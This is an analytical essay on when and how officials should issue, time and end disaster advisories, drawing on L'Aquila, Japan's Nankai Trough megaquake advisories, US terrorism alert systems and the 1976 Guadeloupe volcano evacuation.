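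Officials would not necessarily have been right to evacuate L'Aquila. *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2009) gives a 2 to 5% chance that a moderate earthquake will be followed by another at least as large. In 2010 the same researchers published a cost-benefit study of evacuating the city's most vulnerable buildings on the evening of 5 April. Valuing a life at €1 million and evacuation at €500 per person per day, they found that the probability was too low to justify it. The study's method and result appear in slides by Zechar, Wiemer and colleagues, *Predictability experiments of earthquakes in Italy*.

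Under those assumptions, evacuating someone for a day is worthwhile if their risk of dying is above one in 2,000. A rough check supports the result. The earthquake killed about one person for every 200 it drove from their homes, so even a 1% chance of the earthquake would have meant an individual risk of around one in 20,000. The risk was higher in the weakest buildings, but it would have had to be ten times higher to reach the threshold.

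The threshold depends heavily on the assumed cost, though. Zechar and colleagues also tried costs as low as €5 per person per day, which lowers the threshold to one in 200,000. Vittorini's family was thinking of spending one night outside, which costs far less than closing businesses and housing thousands of people. The probability was too low to justify evacuating L'Aquila, but it may well have been high enough to justify a cold night outside. The reassurance did harm by persuading people to give up a simple precaution they were already inclined to take.

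Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter, accusing them of giving the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information" about the hazard. Scientific societies around the world protested that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, though the charges were not about failing to predict it. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome a year later.

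Jordan opposed the prosecution, but thinks the authorities let Giuliani's predictions trap them into answering a yes-or-no question about whether a larger earthquake would come. They could not answer it, and many people took their reassurances to mean no. They could have said that a large earthquake was much more likely than usual but still improbable, and that anyone in an old building who wanted to sleep outside had good reason to.

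### Should officials publish low probabilities?

After the earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission chaired by Jordan how to handle such situations. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) recommended the practice of that name, in which officials continually update and publish the short-term probability of damaging earthquakes.

They begin with the problem of basing alarms on low probabilities. If the chance of a large earthquake is always low, an authority that sounds an alarm at a low threshold will issue almost nothing but false alarms, one that waits for a high probability will miss almost every earthquake, and no threshold avoids both errors. Publishing the probability itself gives people more information than an alarm would.

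They also argued that official silence leaves room for rumours and amateur predictions, as it had in L'Aquila. They wanted officials to publish probabilities in quiet times too, so that people would know the ordinary figures before they had to interpret an unusual one.

The commission acknowledged that it had little evidence that forecasts save lives. Nobody had convincingly shown that short-term forecasts add to the protection already provided by long-term hazard maps and strict building codes. The commission also found no formal method for turning a probability into a decision, and it recommended setting thresholds based on costs and benefits. More than a decade after L'Aquila, Azarbakht and Douglas wrote in *Decision support system for community earthquake drills* (2022) that there was still no comprehensive framework for such decisions.

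California has used thresholds since 1991. Its expert council uses four levels to classify the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more within three days.

| Level | Chance within three days | Use from 1991 to about 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Above 25% | Never reached |
| B | 5 to 25% | Reached twice |
| C | 1 to 5% | About ten alerts |
| D | 0.1 to 1% | More common, but no formal alerts |

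Japan's northern advisories would only just reach Level C, since 1.05% of the earthquakes in the world catalogue had a great successor within three days. Hirata's one in several hundred for the Nankai Trough would fall in Level D, for which California does not issue a formal alert. (The comparison is loose, because the Japanese counts begin at a higher magnitude.)

Two weeks before the L'Aquila earthquake, a swarm of more than fifty small earthquakes struck near Bombay Beach, at the southern end of California's San Andreas fault. The largest had a magnitude of 4.8. The council met by telephone three and a half hours later and estimated a 1 to 5% chance of a major earthquake over the next several days, 100 to 500 times the background probability. No larger earthquake followed. The council's advice took another day to reach the state's local emergency offices, and the state did not issue a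 public advisory, although it had issued one in 2001 after a smaller earthquake farther from the fault. Jordan and colleagues cite this as inconsistent practice, and Jordan, who sat on the council, admitted that its procedures fell short of what his commission recommended.

Other seismologists doubt that numbers like these are useful. Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that such forecasts describe an increase from "practically impossible" to "extremely unlikely". Defenders had already replied to similar criticism in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness*. They wrote that earthquake probabilities rise and fall over days to years with nearby seismic activity, and that publishing them is meant to inform people's decisions. A news report on the exchange, *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques*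 (2014), adds that the defenders saw public communication as part of a wider effort to improve safety.

Wang's description is fair, but whether an extremely unlikely event deserves attention depends on the size of the loss and the burden of the precautions. In the hypothetical example, an increase from 0.1% to 1% is enough to make a week of readiness worthwhile. A more serious criticism would be that any precautions easy enough to pass the rule at 1% are ones people should take all year anyway. That is true of roping the gas cylinders, but not of keeping someone awake to listen for the alarm, which people can manage for a week but could not bear for a year.

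Douglas and Azarbakht's study gives some idea of how often forecasts would be useful. They multiplied the ordinary chance of strong shaking across Europe by 10, 100 or 1,000 and checked where precautions of different costs would pass the rule. Precautions that cost less than 1% of the loss they prevent were worthwhile in the more earthquake-prone parts of the Mediterranean region. In northern Europe, precautions would be worthwhile only if the rise in probability were very large or the cost very low. These results are probably a little too favourable, because the study assumed that the raised probability would stay constant for a week or a month, when it actually falls.

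Forecasters can often give much higher probabilities for floods and storms than for earthquakes. A high probability can justify an expensive precaution, such as evacuation before a hurricane, but earthquake probabilities are rarely high enough to do so.

Much of the dispute is easier to settle once publishing a probability is separated from recommending an action. Port managers who know no seismology can use a seismologist's estimate of p to decide whether to close the port, and the seismologist doesn't need to know what closing it would cost. A published probability lets the managers, and each household, apply their own C and L. To recommend an action, officials have to choose one C and one L for everybody, and those values may be wrong for people who are unusually exposed or unusually safe. The commission wanted scientists to supply the probabilities and civil authorities to decide on the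 response, and in Jordan's view L'Aquila showed the trouble with mixing the two roles.

Few households will do the calculation, however, so the probability alone is not enough. Officials could publish the probability at all times and recommend a precaution when the probability passes the threshold for it.

Announcing even a bare number does harm if people overreact to it. In the invented example, with a chance of 1 in 300, each resident who gets ready gains 20,000 yen on average, and each one who leaves loses 100,000. The announcement does more good than harm only if more than five people get ready for every one who leaves. Officials therefore need to know how people will respond as well as the probability.

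### Thresholds without frequency data

Japan's 1% came from a count of past earthquakes. Officials worried about a volcano with no recorded eruptions, a terrorist plot or a frontier AI model have no such count. They can still use the cost-loss rule, because the threshold C/L does not depend on how likely the event is. They can agree on the threshold before anyone is under pressure, then ask experts whether the probability is above or below it.

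*Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* calculates when evacuation is worthwhile in New Zealand's Auckland Volcanic Field, where the next eruption could break out in a new place. If officials value a life at NZ$4.46 million, a one-month evacuation is worthwhile when the chance of volcanic impact is above about 0.3%. If they expect the evacuation to last three months, the threshold is about 0.8%. If they value a life at NZ$1.8 million, the thresholds rise to about 0.7% and 2%.

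Choices about the length of an evacuation and the value of a life can therefore change the threshold sevenfold, regardless of the volcano's state. These are political choices, and volcanologists have no special authority to make them. In 2009 Marzocchi and Woo worked through similar examples for Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, two volcanoes near Naples, and noted that the civil protection authorities might need to change many of the values substantially.

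Officials can estimate the probability through expert elicitation, in which they ask several experts separately for a probability and a range, then combine the answers. Some analysts first test the experts on questions with known answers, and give more weight to those whose ranges were narrow but usually contained the right answer. The estimates are still judgements, but other people can inspect them and see how much the experts disagree.

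A wide range of probabilities can be enough for a decision. Suppose experts say the chance in the invented example is between 0.3% and 3%. The whole range is above the 0.2% threshold for readiness, so residents should get ready. The threshold for choosing evacuation over readiness, about 1.1%, falls inside the range, so the range is too wide to decide whether anyone should leave.

The way officials combine experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 20%, the average is about 2.1%, which would justify evacuation, but the median is 0.1%, which would not justify even readiness. The cost-loss rule should use the average if all ten opinions deserve equal weight, but then one expert's high estimate can lead to the evacuation of a coast. Officials should choose the method before they see the estimates, or they will be tempted to pick the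 one that gives the answer they want.

The most serious objection to this rule is that an invented probability can justify anything if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose a disaster could kill all eight billion people on Earth. With a life valued at 300 million yen, a precaution that cost a trillion yen and was certain to prevent the disaster would satisfy the rule if the chance of disaster were above one in 2.4 million. The money would be well spent if the chance were one in a million, but almost all of it would be wasted if the chance were one in a billion. No expert can tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so the decision depends on an arbitrary estimate.

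The objection is a good reason not to let the rule decide such cases by itself. But it is weaker against a temporary advisory than against permanent spending, because an advisory needs a trigger. People who fear a disaster equally every week may have a case for permanent precautions, but they have no reason to announce that this week is different. To justify an advisory, they would have to identify something that has changed and explain why it makes the event more likely.

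Officials can also set a minimum probability below which they will not issue an advisory, however large the possible loss. In practice, California uses a minimum of 1%. A minimum protects the public from frequent alarming but groundless notices, but officials will sometimes issue no advisory when a cheap precaution would have been worthwhile, as readiness is at 1 in 300 in the invented example. As a compromise, they can vary the minimum with the precaution, so that a judgement nobody can test is enough for a request to check an emergency plan but not for an evacuation.

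Testing can make such judgements more trustworthy over time. If forecasters give many events a 1% chance, about one in a hundred should happen. The commission wanted every official earthquake model to be tested continuously against later earthquakes. Experts cannot build such a record on unprecedented disasters, but they can build one on smaller, more frequent events in the same field.

If officials refuse to give a probability, people will infer one from whatever else they say. In L'Aquila, many people inferred that the probability was zero.

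## How long should an advisory last, and how should it end?

An advisory should end when extending it by another day would do more harm than good. After an earthquake, officials can estimate in advance when that will be, because the danger declines in a pattern that seismologists have studied since the 1890s. Terrorist plots and volcanic unrest have no known pattern of this kind, so officials need another basis for deciding when to end those advisories.

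### How quickly the danger falls

Aftershocks are most frequent just after the first earthquake. They become rarer quickly at first, then more and more slowly. Fusakichi Omori, a Japanese seismologist, described this pattern in 1894. In the modern form of his law, the number of aftershocks per day, t days after the first earthquake, is

n(t) = K/(t + c)^p

K is larger for a sequence with more aftershocks. The exponent p sets how fast the rate falls and is usually close to 1. The constant c, often a small fraction of a day, keeps the rate finite at the start.

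With p = 1 and c = 0.1 day, the expected number of aftershocks in the first T days is K × ln(1 + T/c). That comes to 4.26K for 7 days, 5.71K for 30 days and 8.20K for a year. The first week therefore has about 75% of the first month's aftershocks and 52% of the first year's. At the end of day 7 the rate is 1.1/7.1, or about 15%, of the rate at the end of day 1. (The seventh day as a whole has only about 6% as many aftershocks as the first day, because so many come in the first few hours.)

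A great earthquake that follows a smaller one behaves roughly like an unusually large aftershock. In the worldwide count behind Japan's northern advisory, 70% of the great earthquakes that came within thirty days came in the first week. In December 2018, a Cabinet Office working group fitted an Omori curve to a longer count for the Nankai Trough. In that count, seventeen earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more had a great successor in a neighbouring area within three years, and seven of the successors (41%) came in the first week. The formula with the values above gives 46%.

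### When to stop

Suppose a precaution costs D per day and would prevent a loss of L if the event came. If h is the chance of the event on a given day, another day of the precaution is worth its cost as long as

D < h × L

This is the cost-loss rule applied one day at a time. People should stop when h falls to D/L. Their past spending doesn't affect the decision, because stopping will not recover it.

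After an earthquake, h is the daily base rate b plus a part that fades, K/(t + c), where K now scales the chance of a great earthquake. Setting h equal to D/L gives the stopping day:

t = K/(D/L − b) − c

If D/L is below b, there is no day on which to stop.

For the invented coastal resident, readiness costs 30,000 yen a week and would prevent an average loss of 15 million yen if a great earthquake struck. Suppose the chance of one in the first week is 1%, including a base rate of 0.1%. Under the formula above, readiness is worth its cost for about 15 days. Leaving the coast costs 170,000 yen a week more than readiness and would prevent another 15 million yen of loss, so it is worth the extra money for only about a day and a third.

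If the chance in the first week is 7%, as after a magnitude 8 earthquake, leaving is worth the extra cost for about ten and a half days.

These results assume that the daily cost of evacuation, D, is constant. But packing up and travelling cost as much for one night away as for seven, so very short evacuations are less worthwhile than the formula implies. Long evacuations get harder to bear as savings run out and children miss school, so D rises and the stopping day comes earlier. In a September 2017 report, the Cabinet Office plotted the falling chance of an earthquake and the rising difficulty of enduring evacuation over time.

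The rule also gives different precautions different stopping days, so a single expiry date for all of them has to be a compromise.

### Why Japan chose one week

The 2018 working group weighed falling danger against rising burden, but did not put either into yen. It gave three reasons for a week.

The first was the earthquake record. Of 103 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, seven had a great successor in a neighbouring area within a week. Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, six had one in the same area within a week. (The second count gives 0.4%, rather than the northern count's 1%, partly because it includes only successors within 50 km.)

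On its own, this record would support a three-day advisory almost as well as a seven-day one. Six of the seven successors in the magnitude 8 count came within three days, as did all six in the magnitude 7 count, so days four to seven added only one case. With so few cases, this may be luck, and an Omori curve would put about a fifth of the first week's danger in those four days.

The second reason was how long people could tolerate an evacuation. Officials asked municipalities in the Nankai zone how soon a continuing evacuation order would cause seven kinds of serious trouble, including lost school days, lost business and illness from stress. For each kind, most of the 534 that responded answered "about three days" or "about a week". Depending on the kind, 35% to 50% expected serious trouble within three days.

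*Social Responses to "Information Relating to the Nankai Trough Earthquake"* (Yasumoto, Ishihama and colleagues, 2020) reports a postal survey of residents in the cities of Kochi and Shizuoka in the summer of 2018, which received 537 replies, a response rate of 18%. The researchers asked people to imagine an official notice after a magnitude 7 earthquake that had done little damage, and to say how long they could stay away from home if they left. More than 60% said a week or less.

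The detailed answers show less support for a week than this suggests. About 42% named a period shorter than seven days, about 37% named seven days or longer, and most of the rest did not know. In a Kochi district that could expect at least five metres of flooding, only 28% of those surveyed could manage a week. A week is therefore close to the longest period officials could ask for, and many people would go home sooner.

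An earlier survey had a similar result. In May 2017 the newspaper Shizuoka Shimbun asked 415 residents of the prefecture to imagine that a great earthquake had broken the other half of the trough. Of the 167 who said they would leave home and for how long, 36% would stay away for up to three days, 26% for about a week and 22% for about two weeks. But the question had told them that the danger would be extremely high for about three days and remain especially high for two weeks, which probably influenced their answers. Within limits, people may be willing to stay away for as long as officials say the danger is high.

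Quoting a probability could shorten an evacuation. Yasumoto and colleagues asked whether people would stay away if they heard that the chance of a Nankai earthquake was about 10%. Only 11.7% of respondents said they would, and only 3.7% did when the chance was 2%. The question did not specify a period for the probability. Many Japanese people have heard that the chance is 70 to 80% within thirty years, so 10% may have sounded reassuring. Officials who quote a figure to justify a longer evacuation would have to explain that it is for the coming week and compare it with the probability for an ordinary week.

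The working group's third reason applies only after a magnitude 8 earthquake. Rescuers would be busy in the half of the region already hit, so the other half should keep up its precautions for as long as it reasonably could. A second disaster would kill more people if the rescue teams were elsewhere, which makes L larger in the stopping rule.

Officials also needed a period they could fix in advance. In 2018, a panel of seismologists advising the Cabinet Office and JMA considered whether to extend an advisory if earthquakes were still unusually frequent when it was due to end. It concluded that science could not support an extension, because activity after past great earthquakes had varied too much to show whether another was coming. Ending the advisory after a fixed week therefore ignores less useful information than it might seem to. The government revised its guideline in August 2025,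 a year after the first advisory, and the Cabinet Office still described a one-week evacuation at the highest level.

### Two pairs of earthquakes

A modern one-week Alert would have covered the gap between the Nankai Trough earthquakes of 1854, but not the gap between those of 1944 and 1946. In 1854 the second earthquake struck 32 hours after the first (30 according to more recent research), when people who could not outrun a tsunami would still have been away from the coast. In the later pair the gap was two years, so people would have gone home after a week and been there when the second earthquake struck. In both pairs the second earthquake was slightly larger than the first, according to Cabinet Office figures.

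No sensible expiry date would have covered the 1946 earthquake, which came after a gap of two years. On the Omori curve, the first week is about as dangerous as the rest of a two-year period combined, so people would have to stay away about a hundred times as long for roughly the same benefit. Lasting protection, such as an evacuation tower, is a better defence against an earthquake that comes that late.

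The curve supports the second, lower-level week of advice after a magnitude 8 earthquake. The chance in that week is just over 1%, about 16% of the first week's. This is too low to justify keeping most people away from home, but higher than the 0.4% at which officials issue the lower-level notice after a magnitude 7.

By the same reasoning, two weeks is too short. After a magnitude 8, the weekly chance would stay above 0.4% for about a month. To be consistent, officials would have to either keep the lower level for that long or stop issuing it after a magnitude 7. The working group partly recognised this. It noted that the danger would still be higher than after a magnitude 7, and wanted the government to keep reminding people of it while they went about their normal lives.

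### When nothing is known to fade

Officials cannot use Omori's law for a terrorist threat, a volcano, or a frontier AI model with a newly discovered ability. They can still learn from the fact that nothing has happened, but how much depends on how likely they thought the event was.

Suppose volcanologists think there is an even chance that magma is rising towards the surface. If it is, the chance of a dangerous eruption is 10% a week, and if it is not, the chance is zero. The overall chance is therefore 5% in the first week. After ten weeks without an eruption, the chance that magma is rising has dropped to 26%, and after fifteen weeks to 17%, which makes the chance of an eruption 1.7% a week. An evacuation that was justified in the first week may no longer be justified after fifteen, even if the instrument readings have not changed.

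If rising magma meant only a 1% chance of an eruption each week, it would take 69 weeks without an eruption to halve the odds that magma was rising. An advisory about an unlikely event can therefore run for more than a year before the absence of that event becomes a good reason to end it. Without an expiry date or new evidence, officials may never have an obvious time to end the advisory.

The five-level terrorism scale that President George W. Bush created for the United States in March 2002, which ran from green to red, set no end date for a colour, so each stayed in force until an official changed it. Wein (2016), in *Back to Threat-Level Orange and the Need to Update the National Terrorism Advisory System*, counted about a dozen changes. Officials used red only once, for three days in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain. They never used the two lowest levels, so the country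 spent nine years at yellow or above. Wein, a former policy adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, thought people grew tired of being on high alert. Officials had no written criteria for changing the colour, and they could leave it in place without explanation, whereas lowering it would have meant taking responsibility for saying that the danger had passed.

In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the scale with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Officials could now issue an "elevated" alert for a credible threat or an "imminent" one for an impending attack. Each alert had to have an end date because, according to the department's *NTAS Process*, information about threats is "typically perishable". Officials would periodically review an alert's effects and decide whether to change or end it, and it could run past its end date only if they decided to extend it.

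For several years officials issued no public alerts, and *Silent Warning* (Brush, 2014) reported that the new system had never been used publicly. Brush, its coordinator at the department, thought the old scale had lost credibility through overexposure, while the new one risked lacking credibility because the public had never seen it work.

In December 2015 the department added a third kind of notice, the bulletin, which did not require a specific threat. The first one warned about people who became radicalised on their own, and was meant to last six months. Officials renewed it in June 2016 for five months, and again on 15 November until May 2017. Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen later issued the seventh version, which HSToday described as another extension after a review of current threats.

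Each of those bulletins had an expiry date, but the warning continued for years. Wein complained that the same vague notice kept coming back, and that the public would eventually ignore warnings that never ended and contained nothing definite. He also doubted whether artificial expiry dates helped with such general messages. He was right about these bulletins, because a general message about a long-lasting danger is permanent advice, and officials could find a reason to renew it every six months. The expiry date forced a review, but the standard for renewal was too low for the review to matter.

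In September 2023 the department moved its general description of the terrorist threat into an annual assessment, and reserved the advisory system for specific or imminent threats and for changes in the level of threat. The existing bulletin lapsed that November. The next was issued in June 2025, after American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and was set to expire three months later. This bulletin was much closer to a temporary advisory, because officials could point to a recent change.

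### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to erupt steam and ash on 8 July 1976. Earthquakes and explosions continued, and on 15 August the prefect ordered about 70,000 people to leave the area around the volcano. Most stayed away for about three and a half months.

Scientists disagreed about whether fresh magma was driving the explosions. If it was, the volcano might produce an avalanche of hot gas and rock like the one that destroyed Saint-Pierre, on nearby Martinique, in 1902. If the explosions were only underground water turning to steam, they threatened few people beyond the summit. The geologist Robert Brousse reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have been a sign of magma. Claude Allègre, who directed the Paris institute responsible for monitoring the volcano, supported the evacuation. Haroun Tazieff, the institute's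 best-known volcanologist, insisted that steam was causing the explosions and that people could safely stay. They argued in the French press during the evacuation, and Tazieff lost his post. Later analysis did not confirm that the glass came from fresh magma.

In November the French government brought in an international panel of scientists, who judged that a dangerous eruption was unlikely. Officials let the remaining evacuees return in early December. The steam explosions went on until March 1977, but no magma reached the surface and the eruption killed nobody.

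Tazieff was right about the eruption, but that does not show that the prefect was wrong to evacuate in August, when experts disagreed and a mistake could have killed thousands. The length of the evacuation is harder to defend. Officials had not decided beforehand what evidence would allow people to go home, so the decision depended on the same scientists who were attacking each other in public. The outside panel gave the authorities a way to end the evacuation. If they had arranged in August for such a panel to meet after a month, they would have had that chance in September.

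### Four ways to end an advisory

| Method | What ends the advisory | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | A date set at the start | The danger fades at a known rate | Officials ignore new evidence |
| Ending on evidence | A sign that officials chose in advance | Instruments can track the cause | The advisory has no maximum length |
| Stepping down | A series of dates or signs, with the most burdensome advice ending first | Precautions differ greatly in cost | People lose track of the current advice |
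| Renewal | The expiry date, unless officials decide to continue | Nobody knows how long the danger will last | Renewal becomes a habit |

When a slow slip triggers an advisory in Japan, the advisory's length depends on how long the slip lasts. Officials have no statistics for how often a great earthquake follows a slow slip, so they cannot choose a period in advance. They wait until the movement stops, and then for about as long again as it lasted. If the plates slipped for five days, the advisory would end after about five more days without a new change. Waiting longer after a longer slip is reasonable, since a two-day pause means little in a movement that has gone on for a month. Some slow slips in the Nankai Trough last for months or years, and an advisory for one of those would become permanent advice. The panel of seismologists avoided this by excluding them, because they move too slowly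 to count as a sudden change.

Officials can combine these methods. After an earthquake, a fixed expiry date with a step down is hard to improve on, because everyone can plan around it and new observations would rarely justify a change. Yasumoto and colleagues found that 80% of residents would leave home, or stay away, if many people around them did. If neighbours ended their precautions on different days, those who stopped first could therefore lead others to stop too. In the Shizuoka Shimbun's survey of mayors, about half wanted a common response because the information was uncertain. The 2017 working group recommended a way for everyone to start and stop precautions together, perhaps with some discretion over stopping.

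For a threat with no known decay, renewal is the safest default, but only if officials first ask whether they would issue the advisory today if none were in force. Several of the American bulletins would probably have failed that test. Officials could also publish the new evidence behind each renewal, or have different experts decide, since people who issued an advisory may be reluctant to end it.

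### How officials worded the endings

When an advisory ends without a great earthquake, officials have to tell people they can relax without telling them they are safe. The Cabinet Office's working group wrote model messages for this in 2018. After a magnitude 7 earthquake, officials would announce that seismic activity had gradually declined, that a great earthquake was still possible, and that people should live normally while keeping that possibility in mind.

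The actual announcement on 15 August 2024 was similar. In *Governor's Comments on Lifting the Special Caution Regarding "Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory"*, Tokyo governor Koike (2024) quoted the disaster management minister, who lifted the call for special precautions at 17:00 and asked people to keep checking their everyday preparations. Koike said the call was lifted because nobody had observed anything unusual that could lead to a new major earthquake, and because the likelihood of one decreases with time.

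Only the second reason was valid. A new trigger would have led to a new notice, but the absence of unusual signs was not evidence of safety, since most great earthquakes occur without them. Listeners could easily have thought scientists had checked the fault and found it harmless. The model message has a related weakness because it assumes that activity has declined. The advisory would end after a week even if aftershocks were still unusually frequent, and officials would then need different wording.

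The governor of Ehime prefecture, on the threatened coast, also announced the end of the advisory to residents. In *Requests Following the End of the Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory* (Nakamura, 2024), he told them that the threat had not disappeared and asked them to check evacuation routes, family contacts, emergency supplies and furniture, and to carry on with daily life without hoarding. Officials had asked for much the same during the advisory, and residents would have struggled to find anything they could now stop doing. This is partly a fault of the advisory, which mostly repeated permanent advice, so ending it could not change much.

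The northern advisories asked people to be ready to leave at once, which gave officials a definite request to end. When they ended it in December 2025, they said a megaquake had become somewhat less likely. On 27 April 2026, Kota Iwamura of the Cabinet Office told reporters that the period of special caution had ended but that "this does not mean the possibility of a major quake has disappeared" (The Standard, 2026). He added that one could strike suddenly, without earlier tremors.

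All these statements were true, but they combined the constant base rate with what remained of the increase after the first earthquake, which continues to fade. The worldwide count allows a rough comparison of the two. Of the 1,529 earthquakes, eight were first followed by a great earthquake between the eighth and thirtieth days, which is about 0.16% a week. The base rate for the northern trenches is about 0.1%. So by the end of the advisory, more than half of the remaining danger was probably the ordinary danger of living there.

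Officials opened the April advisory by giving a probability, and they could have ended it the same way. They could have announced that the weekly chance of a great earthquake had fallen from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600, compared with 1 in 1,000 in normal times. They could also have told people that they no longer needed to sleep with a bag beside the bed, but should keep it packed.

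## What should people be told to do?

On the evening of 8 August 2024, after Japan's first megaquake advisory, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked people to recheck their preparations and be ready to flee as soon as an earthquake struck. The next day he asked them to carry on with ordinary life, including holiday travel and visits home, Jiji Press reported. Both requests made sense for an event with about a 0.4% chance of happening, and a person could follow both. But many people could not work out what the requests meant for swimming, taking a train or sleeping at night.

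### Ready to flee, day and night

In August 2024, officials mostly gave permanent advice, asking people to check evacuation sites and routes, food stocks, whether furniture was fixed in place, and how to reach family. According to the Cabinet Office's review that December, they also asked people to go to bed ready to flee at once and to keep an emergency bag with them at all times. Only these two requests were specific to that week, but people later told officials that they had not understood what to do beyond their usual preparations.

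Some residents never heard the request. A Cabinet Office survey of 571 municipalities that autumn found that some had told residents to sleep in clothes they could flee in, with shoes and a bag by the pillow, while others had said there was no need to do anything special or change daily life. Only 22% of the municipalities said they had known the system well enough to respond promptly, and another 65% had known something about it but hesitated over what to do.

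In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made much the same double request of people in the north, asking them to continue their social and economic activities but stay ready to evacuate if they felt any shaking (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae on the Earthquake*, 2025). This time the public received more concrete advice, which Newsday (2025) described as sleeping in day clothes, with a helmet, shoes and a grab bag at the bedside.

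Officials said people reacted calmly in December 2025, and Newsday blamed the ambiguity of the 2024 advisory for the panic-buying and closures that followed it. Ambiguity can only be part of the explanation, because officials had asked people to sleep ready to flee in 2024 too. By December 2025 the country had also been through one advisory that passed without a disaster, and the new one did not fall in the middle of the summer holidays. Still, it is easier for people to check whether they have put their shoes beside the bed than whether they are taking "special caution".

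### Beaches, trains and fireworks

Officials had left most decisions about public places to whoever ran them. Hiratsuka, a seaside city south-west of Tokyo, put up a red flag and warned people not to swim, as a photograph in The Star's *No unusual geological strains observed in Western Japan amid megaquake alert* (2024) shows. On the Izu peninsula, only some authorities closed their beaches. Izu City kept its beaches open and made regular announcements, but its officials later told the Cabinet Office that they would prefer a common standard. At Mihama beach, also on the peninsula, staff of the local tourist association timed the escape route and found that swimmers at the farthest point could reach high ground within four minutes. So they kept the beach open and made maps of the route for the 2,500 to 3,000 cars they expected.

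Railways also responded in different ways. Shizuoka prefecture reported that trains on the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka, ran slowly through the area and that all Fujikawa expresses were cancelled, while most other public transport ran normally. In the Cabinet Office's survey, one railway said it had calculated how slowly its trains had to run for the early warning system to stop them before the strongest shaking arrived. Another slowed every train after looking at what other companies were doing. A third ran its normal timetable because the government wanted economic life to continue.

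Organisers of summer events had only days to decide whether to go ahead. One city cancelled its first event but went ahead with its fireworks on 10 August, for which it expected its biggest crowd. Another authority called off a tsunami evacuation drill at a beach so that its staff could stay on alert. Tokushima went ahead with Awa Odori, a dance festival that draws more than a million people over five days to streets where a tsunami could be one to two metres deep. The city had decided beforehand not to ask for a cancellation at this level of advisory. It drew up a plan to move up to 70,000 people out of the area in about 40 minutes, and used the three days before the opening to put up maps, light the refuges and brief the stewards. Its officials admitted that they could not have done this if the advisory had come just before the festival.

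Holidaymakers received contradictory advice. Higashi Osaka asked its residents to avoid "unnecessary and non-urgent" travel, according to ABC News' *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion. What does it mean?*, although the prime minister had asked people to keep travelling. Hirata later told The Japan Times that the government had not recommended cancelling trips or avoiding the coast. When customers rang one tour company to ask, it had no policy and could only tell them to continue their holidays.

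Managers of care homes had perhaps the hardest decision, since their residents are slow to move and moving can harm them. In the survey, 42 municipalities had taken some step for schools or welfare facilities, from cancelling summer classes to securing wheelchairs. One had designated areas that older people should leave in advance under the highest-level notice, but could not look after frail people in a shelter for a week.

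Some of these differences were justified. A beach four minutes from a hill and a beach with flat land behind it should get different instructions, and one town had a good reason to cancel a mountain-top camp, because a landslide on the only road could have cut it off. But some authorities copied their neighbours, and one explained that being seen to hold events would have been awkward, given residents' feelings. Companies that operate in several municipalities had to follow different instructions in each.

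The government's guideline had concentrated on the highest level and offered little on the lower one, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025). Local governments asked for standard responses. Under the revised guideline, which the Cabinet Office announced on 7 August 2025, railways should, in principle, run as usual at the lower level. Builders on public works should pause or safeguard any work on slopes, at height or within a tsunami's reach. For other organisations, the Cabinet Office appended cases such as Tokushima's and asked each to decide in advance how to balance safety against normal activity. This will help organisations that do the planning, but the operators of two neighbouring beaches can still make opposite decisions for no good reason.

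### What a message has to contain

Researchers had spent decades studying how people respond to warnings before Japan designed its advisories. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed that work in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990) and concluded that a warning should tell people who is issuing it, what the hazard is, which places are in danger, how much time there is, and what to do. It should also be specific, consistent, accurate, clear and certain.

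Mileti and Sorensen advised officials to speak with certainty even when the hazard itself is ambiguous. In an advisory about a 0.4% chance of an earthquake, this has to mean certainty about the advice. Officials cannot know whether the earthquake will come, but they can say definitely that people in the flood zone should sleep with their shoes beside them until Thursday.

Mileti and Sorensen also described how people have to understand a warning, believe it and decide that it applies to them before they act on it. Along the way they look for confirmation by ringing relatives, turning on the television or checking what the neighbours are doing. This is a normal response to surprising news, though officials sometimes mistake it for distrust. People who receive an incomplete message have more to look up.

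*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes how people decide what to do when warned of a hazard. They consider the official message along with what they can see for themselves and what others around them do. They use this information to judge the threat, the possible protective actions, and the authorities and other people involved. They ask in turn whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best and whether they must do it now. If they cannot answer one of these questions, they usually look for more information before acting.

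The model helps to explain what happened in August 2024. Kishida asked people to keep travelling but cancelled his own trip abroad at the last moment, and Jiji Press reported that some in the government thought the cancellation had influenced the public. A resident who heard "carry on as normal" and then saw a closed beach and a prime minister staying at home had reason to think that officials privately expected something worse. Inconsistent local decisions about beaches therefore also affect people who had no plans to swim, because they treat the closures as evidence about the danger.

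Lindell and Perry also reviewed studies of why households prepare for earthquakes. Whether people adopted a precaution depended more consistently on how well they thought it would protect them than on its cost or the effort involved. Officials should therefore explain what each precaution is for. Advice to sleep in your clothes, for example, sounds odd until people know that dressing in the dark could use up several of the minutes they have.

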